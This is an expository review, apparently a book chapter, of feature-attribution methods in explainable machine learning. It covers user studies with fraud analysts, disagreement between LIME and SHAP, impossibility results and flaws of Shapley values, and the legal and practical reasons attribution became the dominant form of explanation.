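*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real online purchases that were hard for a deployed model to classify. They first saw only the purchase data, then the data with the model's risk score, and finally both with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a program that implements the Saabas method. Each explanation listed six features. The analysts reviewed 200 purchases in each of the first two stages and 300 with each explanation method.

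The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy from 62% to 51%. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, so 51% was about as good as guessing. Accuracy with explanations was 57% to 60%, but the improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in a more realistic setting and got different results, reported in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. The same analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition, of which about 15% were fraudulent, as in their normal work. They could also pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. In two new conditions, the explanations were made of random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

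The researchers also measured lost revenue, because accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counted as a $300 loss, which included fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a legitimate one counted as an $80 loss, because the customer might pay another way. Approving every purchase would have been about 85% accurate, even though it would have let through all the fraud.

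| Information shown | 2021: accuracy | 2021: seconds per case | 2022: accuracy | 2022: seconds per case | 2022: revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
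| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the 2022 experiment, the score saved time without significantly changing the revenue lost. None of the explanations significantly improved on the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down. Random features did about as well as real explanations.

The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with real explanations. They were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower, so they could recognise a bad explanation, but this had little effect on their decisions.

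The 2022 experiment better reflects the analysts' actual work, but both experiments relied on the same three people. The analysts also used SHAP before the other explanations and saw the random and irrelevant features last, so SHAP's slower times may partly reflect a lack of practice.

### Eight versions of the Shapley value

Changing how SHAP handles absent features might improve decisions even if the usual SHAP values don't. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions, including marginal values, conditional values and values measured from a baseline of zeros. The study's 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of fraud, credit, income or maternal health cases. Each review showed the model's score, and most also showed a chart of the four largest Shapley values.

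No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates were imprecise, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The choice of version had a clearer effect on people's opinions. Conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation. Participants found the charts clearest when the method drew each absent feature independently from the data, and most confusing when it used a baseline of zeros.

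Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the rise in confidence as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The warning is reasonable, but people can feel more confident without following more bad advice. Bansal and colleagues' results are more direct evidence of automation bias because they show accuracy falling when the AI was wrong.

### Automatic scores and usefulness to people

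Researchers often rank explanation methods by automatic scores, such as how quickly the model's output changes as they remove the highest-ranked features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that such scores didn't predict which explanations people would find clear or feel confident using. People tended to feel less confident using explanations that concentrated on a few features, although designers often assume that shorter explanations are easier to use.

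Studies of image models that measured usefulness more directly reached similar conclusions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested how well explanations helped 1,150 people predict a model's decisions. SmoothGrad was the most useful attribution method, but no faithfulness score predicted when a method would help. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen had people classify photographs with an AI's help. Heat maps were no more effective than showing similar training pictures. On the harder task of identifying dog breeds, people who used heat maps did worse than the AI alone. The heat maps' scores on automatic evaluations correlated poorly with how well people and the AI performed together.

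These results don't make the automatic scores worthless, but even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help anyone decide whether the prediction is right.

### Why the results vary

How much an explanation can help depends on the task. If the AI is much more accurate than its users, persuading them to agree with it will usually improve their decisions. If they are about equally accurate, the harm of accepting more wrong answers can cancel out the benefit of accepting more correct ones. Explanations may be more useful for finding a fault that affects many predictions than for judging a single one. The students who saw LIME's explanations of the husky classifier could notice snow in several pictures, whereas a fraud analyst has to judge one purchase at a time.

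Experience with machine learning made Kaur and colleagues' participants more accurate and more cautious, but experts in the subject a model deals with don't all prefer the same explanation method. Sutoyo, Avgeriou and Capiluppi (2026), in *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning*, asked software experts to judge explanations of a model that finds reports of design shortcuts. The experts considered both LIME and SHAP useful and generally preferred LIME for its clarity. In the 2021 fraud study, the analysts gave LIME the lowest ratings for helping them decide faster. LIME's explanations had used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of the explanations. The fraud experiments also show that such opinions about explanations can be a poor guide to performance.

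An explanation is also unlikely to help if it repeats what the reader already knows. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model relied on the same signals as the analysts. If an explanation points out that the billing and delivery addresses differ, an analyst who has already compared them learns nothing new about the purchase. In interviews, the analysts asked for more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was useful because it showed the researchers a pattern they hadn't known a model would learn. They could recognise it as dangerous because they knew how hospitals treated asthmatic patients, information the model lacked.

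## Why methods disagree, and what has been proved about their limits

Different methods can give opposite explanations of the same prediction, even when each is applied correctly. The sickness score, 5F + 5C − 8FC, is an example simple enough to check by hand. The table lists the answers from earlier sections for the patient with both a fever and a cough. Within each row, the two symptoms get the same value because the formula treats them alike.

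| Method | Value for each symptom | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −3 | How fast does the score change if this symptom gets slightly stronger? |
| LIME, equal weights | +1 | How much does the symptom add on average, with and without the other one? |
| LIME, local weights | −1/3 | What is that average if cases closer to this patient count more? |
| Shapley value or integrated gradients, symptom-free baseline | +1 | What is the symptom's share of the 2-point rise from a score of 0? |
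| Shapley value, population in which half have each symptom | −0.5 | What is its share of the 1-point fall from the average score of 3? |
| Integrated gradients, both symptoms at half strength as baseline | −0.5 | What is its share of the 1-point fall from that baseline's score of 3? |

Each value is the correct answer to the question beside it, but it can mislead a reader who has a different question. A doctor may want to know whether curing the fever would lower the score. Curing it would raise the score from 2 to 5, so a doctor who expected a lower score because of the +1 would be wrong. The gradient gives the right direction here, but it can fail for large changes, as it did for the function that saturates.

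Methods can also disagree because some of them are unreliable. Two LIME runs can differ through sampling noise alone, and some image methods gave nearly the same heat map after researchers randomised the network's weights.

### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

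Most interviewees looked at the top five to ten features and counted two explanations as disagreeing if they listed different features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Many also checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought the methods' raw numbers weren't comparable, since LIME returns regression weights and SHAP returns shares of an output.

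The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method ranks the features of a loan decision as income (+), debts (−), age (+), and another ranks them as income (+), age (−), debts (−):

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 3/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
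| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two orders | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The data covered 4,937 defendants scored by COMPAS (seven features), 1,000 German loan applicants (20 features), news sentences and photographs. They used enough samples that more would hardly have changed the explanations, and for the defendants Kernel SHAP evaluated all 128 subsets of the features, so sampling noise can't account for much of what they found.

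For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the first two methods disagreed strongly with the last two. One would expect this from their definitions, since the gradient and SmoothGrad measure a rate of change, while the other two multiply a rate by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

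Methods generally disagreed more when there were more features. For the news sentences, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of these measures are stricter than others. If a second method moves the last of 11 words to the top and keeps the others in order, every word changes position and rank agreement drops to 0. Feature agreement is lenient on the defendant data, because any two lists of five features out of seven share at least three. The negative correlations are more worrying, because they mean that two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders.

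In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for the defendants and said which one they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. Their main reasons were that a method had better theory or a more recent paper (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), or that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%), none of which involves checking the explanation against the model.

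Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed a personal rule, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way to decide. Only two proposed measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper's figure of 86% for those who used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do represents 12 of these 14 people.

### An impossibility theorem

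In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that explanations from any complete and linear attribution method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail to contain the answer a user needs. Choosing the better of two explanations doesn't help when both lack that answer. Completeness again means that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

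Three hypothetical models score loan applicants by income alone. The applicant earns 40,000, the baseline is an income of zero, and each model's score changes linearly between the incomes shown.

| Income | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| 20,000 | 55 | 70 | 55 |
| 40,000 (applicant) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60,000 | 65 | 50 | 65 |
| **Attribution to income** | **+10** | **+10** | **−10** |

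With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline score. The attribution is +10 for both model A and model B, yet a pay rise would help the applicant under A and hurt them under B. Model C gives the same scores as A to everyone who earns more than 20,000, but its attribution is −10 because it scores people with no income differently.

The proof generalises this construction. Given any behaviour near the input and any attribution, one can build a model that depends only on the feature in question and behaves that way near the input, then adjust its output farther away until the baseline average produces that attribution. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with other features. Two models that behave in opposite ways near the input can therefore have the same attribution.

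Now suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Let specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right over all the models that rise, and sensitivity the lowest chance over all those that fall. The theorem states that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already reaches 1, with a half for each.

The theorem has two main assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the input, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second assumption, but linear models don't, and a user can recover a linear model's weights from its attributions.

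This result covers the worst case, and explanation methods might work better on the networks people train in practice. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested how well each method's explanations predicted whether raising the feature raised the output, and whether the output was especially sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

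The first test treated a positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. SHAP's definition doesn't imply this, so the results are evidence against this way of using SHAP, not against its arithmetic. But people do use SHAP in similar ways. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. That inference is invalid because positive and negative effects can cancel.

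*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even when a simple function has just one group of correlated features. As a remedy, it proposes scoring groups of features together.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem does not rule out other ways to answer the same questions. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes to a feature. For larger changes, the user can change the feature and run the model again. In the loan example, one run at an income of 60,000 is enough to tell model A from model B at that income.

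Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs this approach needs to test a possible watermark covering ten pixels. The user wants to know whether changing those pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs on random changes will detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is about a tenth of the runs Kernel SHAP needed for one prediction in the earlier example with 30 features. However, the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and each new question needs its own test.

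### What one explanation reveals about a complex model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues studied how much a local explanation reveals about the rest of the model in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). Suppose an auditor knows only that a bank's model belongs to some class of functions. Seeing the model's prediction for one applicant rules out every function that gives a different output for that applicant. An explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex set, as measured by how well its functions can fit random labels.

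| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with small gradients and little curvature |
| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function | A function with a limit on how fast its output changes |
| SHAP | Any decision tree | A shallow tree |
| Anchor | Any decision tree | A shallow tree |

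The limits of explanation methods are easiest to see with gradients, because adding a tiny ripple to a function can give it almost any gradient at one point while hardly changing its output anywhere. Unless an auditor knows that the model has no such ripples, they can't infer anything about one applicant from the model's gradient for another.

Counterfactual explanations have the same weakness. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. If the score can change only slowly with income, incomes close to £45,000 must also score close to the cut-off. Without such a limit, the bank could approve at £45,000 and refuse at £45,001. A developer can make explanations informative by disclosing how smooth or simple the model is, or by stating a region around the applicant where the explanation holds.

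Günther and colleagues conclude that without such additions, explanations of complex models provide no tangible information. That is too strong if "information" has its ordinary meaning, because the refused applicant has still learned one income that would have led to approval. Their result concerns what someone can infer about other inputs, which is what an auditor needs. They also doubt that current methods are appropriate for Article 86 of the EU AI Act, which gives people affected by certain AI decisions a right to an explanation.

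These results assume that nobody has deliberately made the explanation misrepresent the model, but Popoola and Sheppard (2026) note in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that people can do this.

### High scores for irrelevant features

Even exact, honest Shapley values can conflict with relevance as Huang and Marques-Silva define it, which requires a feature to appear in some minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a two-feature example in which the only relevant feature gets a score of 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.25. Rescaled and retold as a model of phone bills, it looks like this:

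| Plan | Makes calls | Predicted bill |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | Yes | 30 |
| Flat rate | No | 30 |
| Pay per call | Yes | 40 |
| Pay per call | No | 0 |

All four cases are equally likely, so the average bill is 25. The customer has the flat rate and makes calls. Knowing only that the customer makes calls raises the expected bill to 35, and knowing only that the customer has the flat rate raises it to 30.

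Calls add 10 if they come first and nothing if they come second, so their Shapley value is +5. The plan adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. Yet the plan alone determines this customer's bill, which would be the same with no calls.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* checked every possible input to two published decision trees, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature had a Shapley value of larger magnitude than a relevant one for 19.7% of the inputs to the first tree and 16.8% of those to the second. In one meningitis case, the patient's age and the absence of vomiting were enough to guarantee the prediction. The absence of vomiting had a Shapley value of 0.045, while the absence of a spotty rash, an irrelevant feature, had a value of −0.143.

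These percentages give every combination of symptoms equal weight, including combinations that doctors may never see, so the rate among real patients could be higher or lower. But in the meningitis case, the irrelevant feature's score is three times the size of the relevant one's, which is hard to dismiss as a rounding problem.

The earlier reply, that Shapley values measure something other than relevance, applies here too. The plan's SHAP value is zero because two effects cancel. SHAP interaction values would show them separately, as the plan's own effect of +5 and a joint effect of −10, half of which is assigned to the plan. This defends the calculation well, but it doesn't help someone who sees an ordinary SHAP plot and concludes that the plan makes no difference.

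Another suggested fix, using a different version of the Shapley value, may not avoid the problem. Huang and Marques-Silva report that conflicts were more common in their first experiments with yes-or-no models when they used a version that compares inputs with a fixed baseline. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests the problem arises because methods count some sets of features they shouldn't when assigning importance.

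Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but change the value function, which now assigns 1 to a set of features that guarantees the prediction and 0 to any other set. In the phone example, this gives the plan a score of 1 and calls a score of 0. With this change, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

The new score also loses information. For the patient with a fever and a cough, only the two symptoms together guarantee the score of 2, so each gets 1/2. Each would still get 1/2 if the symptoms made the patient's score 20. The new score also has no sign to show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. For models that predict a number, someone has to decide how small a change counts as the same prediction. Checking for a guarantee is also slow for complex models. The researchers' software, nuSHAP, can instead check a sample of inputs, but the guarantee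 covers only that sample.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top features from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0 for handwritten digits but 0.84 for iris flowers, a more mixed result than the "essentially no correlation" they reported. Low overlap also can't show which ranking is more useful, since the two scores are defined differently. According to *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), other groups have proposed alternatives too, including measures that political scientists use to compare the power of voters.

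### Reporting the choices behind an attribution

Sarpong and Commey proposed in 2026 that every study using local attributions should report the assumptions behind them, and drew up a ten-item checklist. It builds on five choices that separate one method from another:

| Choice | Question to answer | Methods affected |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
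| Baseline | What is the prediction compared with? | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Path | What route leads from the baseline to the input? | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbations | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

Reporting the baseline would be enough to explain why one analyst's Shapley value for the patient with both symptoms is +1 and another's is −0.5. Reporting the value function would show whether a SHAP value is marginal or conditional. These details are easy to publish, and nobody can reproduce the numbers without them.

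Sarpong and Commey also cite the impossibility theorem as proof that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but it doesn't prove this, because it concerns what users can infer from complete and linear attributions. Full reporting can't overcome this limit on inference. Even if a bank published every setting behind the +10 for income, the applicant would still have to ask what score the model gives at a higher income.

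## How feature attribution became the default meaning of explainability

By 2018, researchers had published methods that explain a model with rules, typical cases, influential training examples and counterfactuals. Yet Bhatt and colleagues found in interviews that organisations explaining a model usually scored its input features. The possible causes are legal demand, technical convenience, the authority of a theorem, the supply of software and imitation. The evidence is strongest for convenience and ready-made software as the direct causes. The law mattered most in lending, where firms already explained decisions with a short list of factors.

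### The list in American lending law

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, forty years before LIME. The notice described in *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary on the rules, looks very much like a feature attribution. A lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

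The commentary also describes acceptable ways to pick the reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. That average can come from all applicants, or only from those whose total was at or just above the pass mark. Here is an invented scorecard that adds up points for three factors:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Shortfall | Average, applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
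|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 45 | 25 | 35 | 15 |
| Debts | 15 | 35 | 20 | 33 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 15 | 5 | 12 | 2 |

Income is the main reason under the first comparison and debts under the second, and the CFPB accepts either. The two averages are baselines, although the commentary doesn't use that word. For a scorecard like this one, each shortfall is also the factor's marginal Shapley value with the sign reversed, so the lender can compute that value by subtraction. SHAP produces the same kind of list for models with joint effects, where no factor has its own points.

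This close match is the best evidence for a legal cause. A bank that replaced its scorecard with gradient boosting still had to send the same notice, and it could use SHAP to fill it in. But the duty covers only credit, so it can't explain why people also scored pixels and words. The experiments that introduced LIME and SHAP used reviews, newsgroup posts, photographs and handwritten digits rather than loan applications. The duty had also existed for decades before anyone needed a post-hoc method to meet it.

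### Where the list falls short of the law

The reasons in a notice must describe the factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. An attribution may fail this test, because conditional Shapley values and explanations computed from an imitation of the model can both credit a feature that the model never uses. The model's attributions are also irrelevant if an applicant passes the scoring model and a member of staff then refuses the loan, because the reasons must come from the staff member's review.

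The CFPB gradually became stricter about complex models. In 2020, the director of its fair-lending office wrote in a blog post that the existing rules were flexible enough for AI. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) reports that the bureau later added a warning that the post's description of the notice requirements was incomplete.

The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) went further and ruled out any exemption for models too complex to understand. In an endnote, the CFPB describes post-hoc explanations as approximations that lenders must be able to validate, and warns that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. This is a serious obstacle for LIME and any other surrogate. Exact marginal Shapley values don't approximate the model in the same way, but the lender still has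 to show that a large value identifies a principal reason for the refusal.

A second circular, in 2023, dealt with vague reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) gives the example of a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shops. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would have to disclose details such as the type of shop or goods. An attribution method scores the features that developers defined. If they combined all of a customer's purchases into one feature, even an accurate score for it would give the lender only a vague reason.

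According to the 2022 circular, Congress wanted the notice to discourage discrimination and to let people correct mistakes or improve their credit. A ranked list serves these purposes only partly. If it includes "unpaid debts", it may help an applicant spot an error in their file, but it doesn't show how much debt they would have to repay or whether repaying it would be enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the act and its regulation, not from the circulars. The regulation changed on 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the statement of reasons.

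### Bank guidance

SR 11-7, the guidance on model risk, created a different kind of demand, for explanations of whole models aimed at a bank's own reviewers and supervisors. *Bulletin 2011-12* (2011), from the OCC, the regulator of national banks, divides validation into three parts. A ranked list of features helps most with assessing conceptual soundness. It can also help with monitoring if the ranking changes, but it contributes little to comparing predictions with actual outcomes.

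The guiding principle of the Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 is "effective challenge," meaning critical analysis by informed and objective people who can get a model changed. A SHAP chart may be useful in that analysis, but the reviewers also need independence and influence, which a chart can't provide.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It does mention "interpretability measures", which it suggests, along with comparisons to other models, when examining a model's theory is impractical. It sets no enforceable standards, is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI. Attribution had already been common in finance for years, so the new wording is more likely a result of the practice than a cause of it.

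### "Meaningful information" in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The phrase doesn't specify a form of explanation, so companies could interpret it in many ways.

Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues (2020), in *The Need for Standardised Explainability*, show how a company could get from this phrase to feature attribution. They worked at Dathena, a company in Singapore, and wrote that organisations must use explainable AI to comply with privacy laws in Europe, Singapore, California and Brazil, which they read as requiring companies to explain the inner workings of their algorithms. They also argued that explaining a decision requires showing how the model's parameters take part in it. But the three methods they presented for black-box models, LIME, DeepLIFT and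 SHAP, which they considered the most influential, all score how much each input contributed to a prediction, and LIME and Kernel SHAP do this without using the model's parameters. A single workshop paper can't show how common this reasoning was.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since clarified what the right requires. In a case from Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court said the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision. The court had held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, but that judgment didn't settle how much information the customer should get, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data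 Subjects*.

According to the summary on Mondaq, the company has to set out its criteria simply, so that people can tell which of their data it used. Handing over an algorithm or a detailed description of every step is not enough. For credit scoring, it may be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

That last option is a counterfactual, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. A ranked list can show which data counted, but not how different data would have changed the result. If European law had determined the choice of method, counterfactuals would have been at least as strong a candidate as SHAP. The law probably increased demand for explanations in general, while other causes determined which kind people got.

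### One number per feature

LIME and Kernel SHAP work on almost any model without retraining. This gave them an advantage over methods such as influence functions, which need the training data and the model's gradients. But it can't be the whole technical explanation for why feature attribution became the default, because anchors also need only a model's outputs, and a counterfactual search also leaves the model unchanged.

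Attribution's other advantage is that it gives each prediction one number per feature, so the results for a whole dataset fit in a table the same size as the data. Software can rank, average or plot those numbers, or compare them from month to month. Counterfactuals have no obvious average, because each one is a different set of changes. Amazon's alerts, which compare feature rankings over time, would have been much harder to build from counterfactuals or rules.

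Users can also get an attribution without making any decisions. For a useful counterfactual, someone must decide which features a person can change, and an explanation based on similar past customers raises privacy questions. Attribution depends on equally important choices, but users can leave them at the library's defaults, so the method seems to need less thought.

This explanation fits tabular data better than images, since an average of many heat maps means little. Heat maps became popular anyway, perhaps simply because anyone can look at one and form an opinion about it.

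### Authority, supply and imitation

SHAP's uniqueness theorem was an unusual selling point because it let users believe they had the only correct attribution. In Krishna and colleagues' online study, participants gave better theory as one of the main reasons for their choices, which is some evidence that the theorem mattered. But LIME spread earlier without one. The theorem's authority can more easily explain why people chose SHAP over LIME than why they chose attribution over counterfactuals.

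The role of toolkits is harder to judge because their support for feature attribution was both a cause and an effect of its popularity. Nearly every general toolkit came to include LIME or SHAP, and often both, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all built Shapley values into their platforms. IBM's AI Explainability 360 launched without LIME or SHAP, but the next release added both. If offering software were enough to set the default, IBM's alternatives should have become more widely used. Those alternatives were newer and some were awkward to install, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that toolkit makers were also responding to what users already wanted.

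Supply had an effect of its own once explanations became automatic. For example, Amazon's AutoPilot started many Clarify jobs, and nobody had to choose between SHAP and another method for them.

Popular methods then become more popular as people copy one another. For example, Zia and Malik illustrate the "relative adoption" of ten explanation methods with a graph of their GitHub stars. A newcomer who chooses from such a graph will pick a popular method, cite it and perhaps give it another star. Citation counts can grow in the same way, since researchers have to compare a new method with the ones reviewers know. Courses and textbooks probably helped too, but their influence is much harder to measure.

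### Asking people why they chose a method

The survey in *Position* offers a rough test of these causes, because it asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project. The main results cover the 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, and they could give more than one answer to each question:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Used feature attribution | 70.6% | 24 |
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
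| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| Chose a method because rigorous research and testing backed it | 29.4% | 10 |
| Had compliance with regulations as a goal | 8.8% | 3 |

Respondents cited convenience and imitation more often than authority. Ease and popularity differed by only two people, so the survey can't show which mattered more. It also can't separate a method's technical fit from the availability of good tools, because it combined "easy to implement" and "well documented" in one option, and a method may be easy to use only because somebody has written a good library for it.

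The 24 people who used attribution named 16 different techniques. This counts against the simplest version of the supply story, in which everybody uses LIME or SHAP because those methods are readily available. The techniques did all produce the same form of explanation, a score for each feature.

At first sight, the survey is evidence against the legal explanation. Only three people named compliance as a reason, so the law can't have been the direct reason that at least 21 of the 24 attribution users chose the method. More of them wanted to understand patterns in data, increase trust or debug a model.

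But the sample is poorly suited to testing legal demand. Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked in academia and 6 in industry. Lenders have the duty to explain a refusal, and a survey of compliance staff at banks would surely give a different figure. Even if these 34 people were a random sample, the true share with compliance as a goal could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 23%. The law may also have had an indirect effect. For example, a software company might build a tool to give banks reasons for their refusals, and a researcher with no legal duties might later use it because it is convenient and tick "easy to implement" in the survey.

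The survey shows why people keep choosing attribution in the 2020s, when the libraries are mature and well known, but it is much weaker evidence of why they chose it in 2017, when data scientists had few libraries to imitate.

Another nine people had used only models they could read directly, and *Position* leaves them out of its main results. Including them lowers the share who used attribution from 70.6% to 55.8%. Attribution was still the most common choice, but 18 of the 43 respondents used a readable model in their project, either alone or with post-hoc methods.

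### Other meanings of explainability

Some researchers used a broader definition of explainability while feature attribution was spreading. In IBM's 2020 decision tree for choosing a method, for example, feature attribution appears on only one branch.

For *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers and organised the need for explanation as a bank of questions that users of AI products might ask. Some concern a single prediction, such as why the system gave this answer and not another. Others concern the training data, how often the system is wrong, or what would happen if the input changed. Feature attribution answers one version of the "why" question. A user who wants to know how often the system is wrong needs an error rate, which Shapley values do not provide.

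Research papers had also moved on by 2023. *Position* counts the topics of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. Concept-based explanations describe a model in terms of ideas such as "striped" instead of separate pixels, and mechanistic interpretability explains a network by its internal components. The table gives the share of papers mainly about each topic at the first and last of the conferences in each column heading, and the average over all six:

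| Topic | ICML 2023 | ICLR 2025 | Average of six conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based explanations | 34% | 34% | 31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 8% | 30% | 19% |
| Feature attribution | 24% | 15% | 18% |

The one-point lead of mechanistic interpretability over attribution means very little, though the larger lead of concept-based work is more convincing. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, assigned the topics, and the researchers agreed with 22 of the 25 answers they checked. A paper could also belong to several topics. The search included papers that used the word "interpretability", which many researchers who study model internals prefer, so the count doesn't isolate what people mean by "explainability".

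The balance also depends on the field. In a smaller count of papers from 2025, 23% of those at CVPR, a computer vision conference, were about attribution and 8% were about mechanistic interpretability. At ACL, which covers language technology, 9% were about attribution and 27% were about mechanistic interpretability.

Attribution was far more common in the survey than in the research papers, even though most of the people surveyed were academics. Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. A project that used SHAP to check a medical model but never led to a paper about attribution would count in the survey but not among the 617 papers. The figures are consistent with attribution having become a routine tool while researchers look for new results elsewhere.

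## From input attribution to tools for studying model internals

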